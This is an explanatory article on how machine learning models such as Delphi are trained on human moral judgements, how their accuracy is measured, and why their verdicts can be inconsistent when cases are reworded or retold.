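# Machine learning of moral judgements, and why the resulting verdicts are incoherent

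## What does it mean for a machine to learn moral judgements?

Machine learning of moral judgements means fitting a statistical model to people's verdicts on many cases, then using the model to judge new ones. A moral judgement here is a verdict that an act, a person or a state of affairs is right, wrong, permissible, good or bad. The best-known system is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The blog AI Weirdness published answers from Delphi's online demonstration, which gave "It's wrong" for "stealing a giraffe from the zoo" but "It's okay" for stealing one "if it's a really awesome giraffe".

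Both cases are theft. The quality of a giraffe gives the thief no claim to it, and a better giraffe is, if anything, a bigger loss to the zoo. The second case also falls under the first, since anyone who steals an awesome giraffe steals a giraffe. It is hard to think of a good reason a person could offer for giving both answers. The pair is more puzzling because Delphi got the plain case right, and then a morally irrelevant phrase reversed the verdict. According to AI Weirdness, adding "if I really want to" had the same effect on all sorts of crimes, including murder.

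### Learning from labelled cases

Delphi was trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with an answer. For example, the situation *s* might be "ignoring a phone call from my friend" and the judgement *j* "it's rude". The judgement is the example's label, which paid annotators or the users of a forum usually supply. The training set is a long list of such pairs, (s₁, j₁) to (s_N, j_N). The model is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes any situation and returns p(j | s), the probability of each possible label given that situation.

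Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, describe the usual way of fitting such a model, which is to adjust its numbers until the following sum is as small as possible:

−[log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)]

Suppose the model initially gives "it's rude" a probability of 0.5 for the ignored phone call. That example then adds about 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to about 0.11, so training moves the model towards whatever the annotator wrote.

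Suppose ten people label the phone call, and seven write "it's rude" while three write "it's okay". If *q* is the probability that the model gives to "it's rude", the ten labels contribute −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q) to the training loss, which is smallest at q = 0.7. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the split among the annotators, whether or not the seven were right. Talat and colleagues argue more generally that even a model that fits its data well and generalises to new cases could at best return the spread of answers that a poll of the same population would have given at the time.

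A model uses the same adjustable numbers for every situation, so it can return a verdict on a case that nobody has labelled. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), a magazine article on Delphi, tried "beat up an ocelot for toys" and got "It's wrong". But each term in the sum concerns a single pair, and none compares the verdict on one situation with the verdict on another, so a model can score well overall while some of its verdicts conflict. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that systems of this type often have no mechanism to enforce consistency.

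Delphi's designers started with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage that has words missing or is cut short, it assigns probabilities to the words that might complete it. Training on very large amounts of writing gives such a network a good deal of information about grammar, the world and what people tend to call right and wrong. The designers then trained the model further on labelled moral cases.

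Chatbots also start from language models, but they usually learn to give moral verdicts as part of further training that covers answers of every kind. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one; a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers also write a list of principles and have a model compare answers against it, which replaces part of the human rating. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that millions of people already use chatbot output to help them make decisions, so the coherence of these general systems matters more in practice than Delphi's.

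### What people judge and what is right

"People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, a claim about what people in fact judge. "Abandoning babies is bad" is a normative claim, a claim about what is right or wrong or what ought to be done. The example comes from Jiang and colleagues. A survey could establish the descriptive claim. It would not thereby establish the normative one, and philosophers dispute whether it would even count as evidence. The two can certainly come apart: smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal behaviour in much of the world, and harmful all the same. (Social scientists sometimes call such prevailing behaviour "normative" too, which causes some confusion in this literature.)

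Delphi's verdicts are hard to classify as either descriptive or normative. "It's wrong" has the grammar of a normative claim, but Delphi's designers ask readers to take it as a prediction of what people would say. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues deny that Delphi is a descriptive model. They hold that a moral judgement ranks possible states of the world as more or less desirable, so a system that issues one is doing something normative, whatever its builders intended. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their critique, argues that a description of a population's morals should contain conflicting judgements, because people disagree, but that a normative system containing them contradicts itself.

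Whether a verdict is faulty therefore depends partly on how one reads it. Nautilus found that Delphi returned "It's okay" for telling a Christian that God does not exist and "It is wrong" for telling a Muslim the same. Both verdicts could be accurate as predictions about American annotators, and the discrepancy would then be a discovery about the annotators. If the verdicts are normative claims, there must be some reason why the listener's religion matters. The descriptive reading can defend some conflicting verdicts, but not the giraffe pair. Few Americans would likely excuse the theft of an awesome giraffe, so the verdict excusing it is probably false as a prediction too.

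Systems also differ in where their verdicts come from. A top-down system derives them from stated principles. For example, a program might calculate which act does the greatest good for the greatest number and approve only that act. A bottom-up system, such as Delphi, learns from many judged cases without first stating principles. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the bottom-up approach. First, general rules are hard to apply when they conflict. In "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule determines which should take priority. Second, somebody has to choose the rules, and using a large collection of other people's judgements instead leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views. It does not remove those views entirely, since the researchers still choose whose judgements to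 collect.

A model fitted to a crowd also picks up the prejudices its members share. The same researchers therefore want top-down constraints as well, and appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts both principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other.

A bottom-up method need not be descriptive, since someone might gather judgements from the bottom up in the hope of finding out what is right. A chatbot trained on written principles mixes top-down and bottom-up methods, because the principles are given in advance and the network learns how to apply them from examples.

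### Four kinds of consistency

People who call a system's moral verdicts "inconsistent" may be making any of four complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A system has repeat stability if it gives the same verdict each time it is asked the same question. A chatbot lacks it if, asked whether it is all right to ignore a friend's call, it answers "no, it's rude" on Monday and "yes, it's fine" on Tuesday. This can happen because chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign them. If a system gave "rude" a probability of 0.7 and "fine" 0.3, and drew its answer afresh each time, two answers would differ 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A system that always returned its most probable label would give the same answer every time.

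A system has wording invariance if it gives the same verdict when a case is reworded without changing the moral facts. Jiang and colleagues report one failure by their own system, which labelled torturing a cat "in secret" as "cruel" but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as "okay", though the two phrases describe the same act.

A set of verdicts is logically consistent if they can all be true together. "Breaking a promise is always wrong" and "breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is okay" cannot both be true. Sometimes a conflict appears only when three verdicts are combined. Nautilus got "It's disgusting" for having a fecal transplant, a medical procedure that can treat disease effectively, and "It's wrong" for "do something disgusting". Taken without exceptions, these imply that a patient who accepts the transplant acts wrongly, which contradicts the sensible verdict that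 accepting an effective treatment of this kind is okay. Any two of these three verdicts are compatible, so a test that looked only at pairs would miss the contradiction.

The remaining kind is the like treatment of like cases, which means judging two cases differently only when there is a morally relevant difference between them. In the examples from AI Weirdness, "a man not cooking dinner" is okay and "a woman not cooking dinner" is not. These verdicts don't contradict each other, since both would be true if women had a duty to cook that men lacked. Objecting to them requires the moral premise that a person's sex makes no difference to whether they should cook. Because testers must already have a view about which differences matter, like treatment is harder to test than the other kinds, such as repeat stability, which they can check by comparing two answers.

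A system can satisfy some of these requirements and fail the rest. A program whose only rule is that women must cook dinner and men need not would give the same verdicts however often or in whatever words it was asked, and those verdicts would never contradict each other, but it would fail to treat like cases alike. A model that always returns its most probable label will give the same verdict each time a question is repeated, but may change its verdict on the cat when the phrasing changes. The four requirements are not wholly independent, though. If two wordings describe the same act, and one verdict permits it while the other forbids it, the verdicts also contradict each other. A system could also meet all four requirements and still be wrong. For example, a program that answered "it's okay" to every act, including murder, would be consistent in all four ways.

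### When a verdict ought to change

A competent judge would change some verdicts when given more details. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, mowing the lawn late at night was "rude", but doing so "if you live in the middle of nowhere" was "okay". The objection to mowing at night is the noise, which doesn't matter if there are no neighbours to hear it. Moral judgements are defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn a verdict that holds by default. A system that kept its first verdict regardless of added details would often be wrong, even though it would look consistent.

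The two giraffe verdicts can both be true if "Stealing a giraffe from the zoo is wrong" means that it is wrong as a rule, with room for exceptions. Delphi's verdicts on bears have that form. It says killing a bear is "wrong" but killing one to save a child is "okay", and these verdicts don't contradict each other. Even on this reading, Delphi fails to treat like cases alike in the giraffe pair, because being awesome does not justify an exception. It made a similar mistake with bears when it kept its verdict for killing "a cute bear" but changed it for "an ugly bear".

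Other cases are more debatable. Nautilus attributes the different verdicts on the Christian and the Muslim to bias inherited from the data, which is plausible. Someone could reply that Muslims are a small minority in the United States and that an uninvited attack on their faith may do more harm there, so the difference might reflect a relevant fact. Delphi gives no reasons for its verdicts, so the verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right. Tests of whether Delphi treats like cases alike are most convincing when nearly everybody agrees that a detail is irrelevant, as with the giraffe, or with the 15 minutes between practising the drums at 12:15pm, which Delphi allowed, and at 12:30pm, which it called rude.

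Research on these systems addresses three questions. The first is whether a model trained on people's judgements can learn normative judgements or only predict what people will say. The second is why the verdicts conflict. The cause might be the people who supplied the labels, the way researchers combined them, or the model's sensitivity to words that carry no moral information, and a remedy for one of these might not help with the others. The third is what would ground the verdicts better than a large set of separately judged cases. Candidates include rules, more carefully collected judgements and training in moral reasoning.

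## How are models taught moral judgements, and how well do they predict them?

Models learn moral judgements from data, which researchers have collected in different ways. Some have asked people to choose between two bad outcomes. Others have used ordinary text, on the theory that books and newspapers already carry their writers' moral views. Delphi's designers used short descriptions of acts, each labelled with a judgement. The choice of data matters because a model cannot learn distinctions that its data leave out.

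### Choosing whom to spare

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way someone dies. Visitors pick the outcome they prefer in 13 such dilemmas per session. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from almost 40 million decisions, collected in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

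The dilemmas vary nine things: whether the victims are humans or pets, how many there are, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether saving them requires the car to swerve. The site combines these features in many ways, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each one by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without it. For example, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The other very strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Preferences also differed between countries, and the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian ones. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so the averages may not describe whole nations.

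A model can learn from such choices by giving each outcome a value. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) did this with Moral Machine data in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. In a simplified version, the value u of sparing a group is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that a person spares group A rather than group B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

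If three pedestrians have a value of 1.5 and a dog has a value of 0.2, the model predicts that 79 per cent of people will spare the pedestrians. Training adjusts the weights until its predictions fit the recorded choices. A person can read the weights to see which factors strongly affect its predictions, which is much harder with a large neural network.

This approach only covers cases that the chosen features can describe, so it can't be used to judge a lie to a friend. A forced choice also records less than a verdict. Someone who spares the child and kills the old man may think that both outcomes are terrible, or that neither should have been at risk, but the data show only a preference for the child.

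### Moral views in ordinary text

The Moral Choice Machine does without judges altogether. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), who describe it in *The Moral Choice Machine*, start with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training on large amounts of text gives sentences with similar uses similar embeddings. The researchers can then take a question such as "Should I kill people?" and check whether its embedding lies closer to that of "Yes, I should" or that of "No, I should not". The bias score of a question q is

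b(q) = cos(q, yes) − cos(q, no)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Should I kill people?" has a cosine of 0.40 with the "yes" answer and 0.49 with the "no" answer. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bias score of −0.09, a negative verdict. If "Should I kill time?" scored 0.46 and 0.43, its bias would be +0.03, a mildly positive verdict. The actual system averages the bias over several phrasings, such as "Is it okay to kill people?". Its average was negative for killing people and positive for killing time, although nobody had labelled either act.

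The encoder learns from text, so its verdicts can change with the text it is trained on. The researchers trained it on books and news from various periods between 1510 and 2008–09 and found that the scores changed. In news from the late 1980s, getting married and becoming a good parent were among the most positive actions. By 2008–09 they had become less positive, while going to work and to school had become more so. This could reflect a change in values or a change in what newspapers covered, since they had other reasons to write about work in 2008–09, including a financial crisis. The score measures which sentences go together, so the method has no obvious way to separate what writers approved of from what they discussed.

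Later studies support the idea that text carries moral information. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and reports that language models arrange moral judgements in their embeddings much as people perceive right and wrong. It also reports that researchers can use a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers to tell which moral concern a passage involves, such as care or loyalty. The models had no specific training on morality. A model that later learns from labelled cases can use this information, so it doesn't have to learn about harm or loyalty from the labels alone.

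### Labelled descriptions

Most of Delphi's training data come from four collections of descriptions paired with moral judgements. *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the system, covers these collections in some detail.

The largest is *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). It takes 104,000 one-sentence situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) read the situations and wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb", each joining a judgement to an action, as in "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Workers also labelled the rules with 12 further attributes, such as whether the action is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel about it, producing 365,000 completed sets of attributes. If every rule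 has at least one set, at least three-quarters of the rules have only one, so most of these labels record a single worker's reading rather than a vote.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the ETHICS collection in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Delphi uses the part made up of one- or two-sentence descriptions, such as "I used the food with permission", which crowdworkers wrote and labelled as acceptable or not. The compilers avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, which is partly why agreement on the labels is high.

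For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers received a norm and wrote a short story around it. They described a situation, an intention, one act that fulfils the intention while respecting the norm, another that fulfils it while breaking the norm, and the likely consequences of each. An act is labelled "good" because the instructions required the writer to produce a good act at that point in the story.

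*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,000 anecdotes from the Reddit forum about bad behaviour, with 625,000 judgements by forum users on who was in the wrong. There are about 20 judgements per anecdote, and the dataset keeps the full split of opinion. In a second part, annotators chose the less ethical of two actions taken from the anecdotes. For example, they rated "telling people to be quiet" as less ethical than "saying thank you". Delphi's data includes only the pairs from *Scruples*, so it doesn't show how opinion divided on each anecdote.

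### Building Delphi's training data

Delphi's designers combined these collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank. To teach Delphi that racist and sexist remarks are bad, they added a fifth source, Social Bias Frames, in which crowdworkers had marked online posts as offensive or not. They then rewrote everything as questions and answers.

| Source | Where the judgement comes from | Items |
|---|---|---|
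| Social Chemistry, as situations | Crowdworkers' rules of thumb | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry, as yes/no statements | The same rules, half of them reversed by a program | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | Writers told to invent a good and a bad act | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Annotators choosing the less ethical of two acts | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Crowdworkers rating posts as offensive or not | 28,242 |
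| ETHICS | Crowdworkers labelling short scenarios | 20,948 |

The bank has 1,670,620 items, 87 per cent of them from Social Chemistry. Most items are rewordings of others, most clearly in *Moral Stories*. Each act appears alone, with its situation, and with its situation and intention, each time as both a statement and a question. With six versions of each act and two acts per story, 12,000 stories produce 144,000 items. Counting each rule, act, post and pair once would leave fewer than 400,000 items.

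The items come in three formats. In the free-form format, the input is a situation or a question about one, and the answer consists of a class (positive, negative or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, the input is a moral statement to accept or reject. A program produced half of these statements by reversing a rule. For example, "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "No, it is kind". In the relative format, the input is a pair of acts and the answer is the more acceptable one. The designers also varied grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza"), punctuation and capital letters so that such differences would affect the model less.

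### From a query to a verdict

Delphi's designers started from Google's T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They used a version called UNICORN, which some of them had earlier helped to train further on tests of common sense, because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, one has to know about electricity to see why a child should not touch an electric socket with a coin. The extra training made little difference. The version of Delphi built on UNICORN chose the right class for 93.5 per cent of free-form items, against 93.3 per cent for a version built directly on T5-11B. The size of the base model mattered more, since a much smaller T5 model reached 91.5 per cent.

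T5 treats every task as turning one piece of text into another. Models of this type normally learn by predicting the answer piece by piece, where a piece is a word or part of a word. For an input x and an answer with pieces y₁ to y_T, one example's contribution to the training loss is

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

Suppose the answer consists of the class "negative", then "it's", then "rude", and the model gives these pieces probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The example then adds 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02 to the loss.

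This loss rewards only the exact wording of the label. If the label is "it's rude", giving a high probability to "it's impolite" lowers the loss no more than giving it to "it's fine". The model can learn that "rude" and "impolite" mean nearly the same thing only from the language model's earlier training, or from seeing both phrases attached to similar acts. Delphi's designers ran 400,000 updates of 16 examples each, and report that four passes through the data take about 72 hours on specialised hardware.

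When Delphi is given the query "Ignoring a phone call from your friend during your working hours", the program first adds a tag marking the input as a single situation rather than a pair. It then splits the text into pieces, and the network converts them into lists of numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so that "call" next to "phone" gets different numbers from "call" next to "names". The network uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each possible first piece of the answer. The program picks one, the network calculates probabilities for the next piece, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Delphi answered this query with the class "discretionary" and the phrase "It's ok", but it answered "It's rude" when the query didn't mention working hours.

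The program generates both the class and the phrase as text, without looking up a rule about phone calls or friendship. The two can disagree. For example, Delphi put wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party in the negative class but gave "It's expected" as the phrase.

### How accurate was Delphi?

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of items not used in its training. With no worked examples in their prompts, GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 60.2 per cent, and its 2023 successor GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent.

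The figures for Delphi and GPT-3 measure different things. Delphi's 92.8 per cent is the share of its written answers that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible, averaged over free-form answers (91.2 per cent) and yes/no answers (94.3 per cent). GPT-3's 60.2 per cent is the rate at which it picked the right class. Delphi averaged about 96 per cent on that measure, so the gap is wider when both models are measured the same way. But when Delphi's designers put 30 worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, crowdworkers accepted 82.8 per cent of its answers, only ten points fewer than Delphi's.

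GPT-3's lower score is a poor guide to what it had learned about morality. It picked the right class for 52.3 per cent of free-form items, while always choosing the most common class would have scored 66.1 per cent. The designers attached a description of each class to the situation and took as GPT-3's answer the combined text to which it assigned the highest probability. Answers obtained this way depend on how natural each description sounds as well as on what the model has learned about the act. The same model did far better when it was given examples showing what sort of answer was wanted.

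Delphi's score also depends on how the classes are counted. The class accuracies above treat "positive" and "discretionary" as one class. When Delphi had to tell all three classes apart, it scored 80.4 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also tested an earlier version on 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from users of the demonstration and from crowdworkers. Raters accepted 80.6 per cent of Delphi's answers and 75.8 per cent of those from GPT-3 with 30 examples. This lead of about five points is half the lead on ordinary test items. The lead would shrink like this if some of Delphi's advantage came from training on data written in the same style as the ordinary test items.

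The learning curve supports the same conclusion. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with 0.1 per cent of the training data, or roughly 1,400 items, and 93.2 per cent on the same measure with the full set. The first 1,400 items can hardly have taught the model most of everyday morality, so it seems likely that they mainly taught it to express what the base model had already picked up from text. The rest of the data roughly halved the remaining errors. The kind of example also mattered. Training on a mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and acts with details ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7 per cent, against 87.1 per cent for simple acts alone, even though the mixed set was seven times smaller.

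To test how Delphi handles added context, the designers wrote 259 cases themselves, building up situations such as the phone call one detail at a time. Delphi judged 88.7 per cent of them correctly. GPT-3 managed 72.6 per cent with 30 worked examples and 75.4 per cent with only three. The designers also checked whether a new detail moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as it moved people's, and they report that it always did. Agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when they also considered the size of the shift. These results are good evidence that Delphi does more than react to a single alarming word, because "killing" appears both in the bear case it condemns and in the one it allows. They are weaker evidence about how it handles the details that users add, because the designers chose cases in which the detail usually matters, while a phrase such as "if it's a really awesome giraffe" tests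 whether a model can ignore a detail.

### How newer models compare

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so Delphi's lead over them does not show how a specialised model would compare with a current general one. Research on general models has mostly used other tests.

In an influential 2023 study, described in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 is the highest possible value. This is striking for a model that nobody had built for the purpose, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and a model can get a high correlation on such a wide range by telling minor wrongs from grave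 ones. Correlation also ignores any constant difference, so it would still be perfect if a model rated every act two points more harshly than people did. And because the scenarios came from existing studies, some of them, perhaps with their results, may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. The 2025 paper casts doubt on the wider idea that language models can stand in for human participants, and offers counterexamples to the claim that a newer model, CENTAUR, can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

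More recent evidence comes from a return to the Moral Machine. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 configurations of language models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with human preferences in the car dilemmas. The study measures the distance D between a model's preferences and people's, and finds that it falls with the model's size S roughly as

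D ∝ S^−0.10

Models get closer to human preferences only slowly as they grow. A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. The trend is fairly reliable across models (the rank correlation between size and distance is −0.73), but size accounts for only about half of the variation. Small models of similar size differed a great deal, and large ones followed the trend more closely. Larger models are often newer and have had more training of other kinds, so size may not be the only cause of the improvement.

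*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a similar finding from 2024, that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. Together, the results suggest that general models have become good at predicting average moral judgements without specialised labels like Delphi's. It is harder to say how good, because a model's distance from average preferences about car crashes can't be converted into an accuracy on everyday situations. A model can also match the average and still get many individual cases wrong.

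### What the labels leave out

All of Delphi's accuracy figures measure agreement with the labels, or with raters much like the people who supplied them. A high score is therefore only as informative as the labels, which leave out several things that matter for moral judgement.

One problem is that they mix morality with etiquette and practical advice. Delphi gave the verdict "It's bad" both for "helping a friend in need with money you stole" and for "drinking milk if I'm lactose intolerant". The first wrongs the owner of the money, while the second is likely to give the speaker a stomach ache. Mixing bleach with ammonia and wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral also fall into the negative class, because there is no separate class for unwise or impolite acts. Accompanying phrases such as "it's dangerous" and "it's rude" preserve some of the difference, but "bad" and "you shouldn't" appear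 with every kind of act.

Jiang and colleagues included all these norms on purpose, citing work in moral psychology which argues that no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. They have a point, since rudeness can be a real wrong and people disagree about where manners end and morals begin. But a blurred line between two categories doesn't make all their members alike, and the argument doesn't justify including health and safety advice. They also argue that several judgements of one act may all be acceptable. For example, marrying one's own mother is "wrong", "disgusting", "not done" and "illegal". That is true, but these descriptions mean different things, and an act can be disgusting or illegal without being wrong.

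The labels also lose context. Crowdworkers wrote the rules in *Social Chemistry 101* with particular situations in mind, but the Norm Bank often pairs the judgement with the action alone. In one item, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags, and the label is "It's fine". The full story explains that he has failed a test and wants to release his frustration physically. All six versions of the item have the same label, including those that omit the test and the frustration. The label still fits Mike, because going to a gym is fine anyway. But if an act is wrong only because of its circumstances, a version that omits them could teach the model that the act is wrong in general. The designers reasonably produced these versions so that Delphi could handle both bare acts and detailed ones, but nobody checked whether the label still fitted without the details.

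The labels also leave out most disagreement. When several people rate an answer, the designers keep the majority opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of the public think an act is rude, and three people picked at random from the public vote on it. The recorded result will be "rude" about 78 per cent of the time and "not rude" about 22 per cent, and neither result will show that the public is divided. Most of the Social Chemistry rules had only one rater. The "discretionary" class cannot distinguish a question that deeply divides people from one that no one cares about, because it also contains acts that nobody objects to, such as eating apples.

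The reason for discarding disagreement comes from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find shared moral principles by collecting many people's judgements and looking for common patterns. On this view personal quirks are noise, and a method that filters them out is doing its job. The designers also defend accuracy against a majority label as a sound way to see which model best reflects average judgement. Both points are fair if the aim is to describe what people share. They work less well as a defence of giving one confident verdict on questions where people share very little. (Whether a shared judgement has any claim to be correct is a separate dispute.)

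Finally, the people who supplied the labels were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, although they had to rely on what the original collections reported about their annotators. They collected no such details about the crowdworkers who rated Delphi's answers, so it is unclear whose views the 92.8 per cent reflects. The effects show in Delphi's answers about other countries. It correctly treats a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it calls eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", when many people there consider it unclean and offensive. A general model trained on far more text may have the same problem. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes that training mainly on English text can skew a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and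 democratic societies, and that the skew may persist when the model works in other languages.

In their defence, Delphi's designers cite studies which find that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and research in law, anthropology and psychology which finds moral norms common to many societies. They also cite critics who dispute the first finding. The defence is most convincing for serious wrongs such as murder, which nearly every society forbids. It is least convincing for norms about table manners and greetings, many of which are in the Norm Bank because it defines morality broadly.

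## Does the verdict change when only the wording changes?

An accuracy score comes from asking each question in one way, so it doesn't show whether the model would give the same verdict if the question were worded differently. Delphi's verdict sometimes changed with the wording, as with its two verdicts on torturing a cat in secret. Single examples like this are hard to interpret, because anyone who tries enough phrasings will eventually get an odd answer. Researchers therefore reword many cases and check whether the verdicts stay the same.

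### Flip rates and noise floors

A tester takes a base case and rewords it, intending to keep the moral facts the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the two versions different verdicts.

Chatbots' answers are partly random, so some verdicts change even when the question stays the same. Testers can measure this noise floor by sending the identical prompt again and counting how many verdicts change.

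Suppose a model judges 100 cases. On 80 of them it always gives the same verdict. On the other 20 it answers "wrong" 70 per cent of the time and "okay" 30 per cent, drawing afresh each time. If a tester sends all 100 questions twice, unchanged, about eight verdicts will differ (20 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 8.4). So if the tester rewords the questions and 8 per cent of the verdicts change, that would not be evidence that the rewording had any effect. If 24 verdicts changed, chance would explain only about a third of them. If a model's answers involve no randomness, the wording must have caused every change.

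### Reddit quarrels retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a large test of this kind. It uses 2,939 posts about quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that also supplied the anecdotes in *Scruples*. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Four models judged each post: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Each model could blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed.

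A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three made surface changes, such as dropping a sentence or adding a remark about the weather, and two changed the point of view. The other six added a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

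The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its last two columns come from a smaller test in which the researchers changed the instructions but not the posts.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface changes | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
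| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Surface changes flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, while repeated runs of the same model on the same post gave different verdicts for 4 to 13 per cent of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after surface changes are largely noise.

This is probably too generous to the models, because the two figures measure different things. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, while a flip is a single verdict on an altered post that differs from the majority of those three runs. If a model gives one verdict on a post 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, three runs will disagree 27 per cent of the time, but one further run will differ from the majority only about 12 per cent of the time. For a model that varies between two verdicts, a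 floor measured in the same way as the flips would be between one-third and two-thirds of the published one, or roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent on average. That is below the 7.5 per cent flip rate for surface changes. GPT-4.1's surface flip rate is nearly double even its published floor.

Surface changes therefore seem to have a small real effect, and some of it may be legitimate. One edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image and flipped the verdicts of at least three models. Some readers would consider those details relevant.

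Sentences meant to sway the models flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts. These flips are harder to count as failures, because the sentences add information. If most of the poster's friends think she overreacted, that is some evidence that she did. But in one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine worsens her anxiety. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him. The new sentence makes him less sympathetic, but whether he should have questioned the tea doesn't depend on how he felt about it afterwards.

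Many of these flips would matter to someone seeking advice. Across all the altered posts, 58 per cent of flips changed whether the narrator bore any blame. The rest only changed how blame was divided, for example from the narrator alone to everyone involved.

### Does it matter who tells the story?

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3 per cent of verdicts, about three times as many as surface changes did. In one version, a neutral narrator told the story in the third person and called the poster "the main person". Although the events were the same, not every flip is necessarily a failure of wording invariance.

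However, a reader can reasonably draw conclusions from who is speaking. People describing their own quarrels have a motive to leave out their worst moments, so a careful listener slightly discounts what they say. A narrator with no stake in the quarrel has less reason to slant the story. The two versions describe the same events but give different grounds for believing they happened that way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge the related problem that retelling a story can subtly change how intentional someone's conduct appears.

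This defence works only if the judge is supposed to doubt the story. If the task is to say who was at fault assuming the account is true, the narrator should make no difference. The flips also don't fit the defence very well, because verdicts moved away from blaming either party alone and towards blaming everyone or no one. A judge who trusted the neutral narrator more would presumably side with the main person more often, since the story still came from that person's account.

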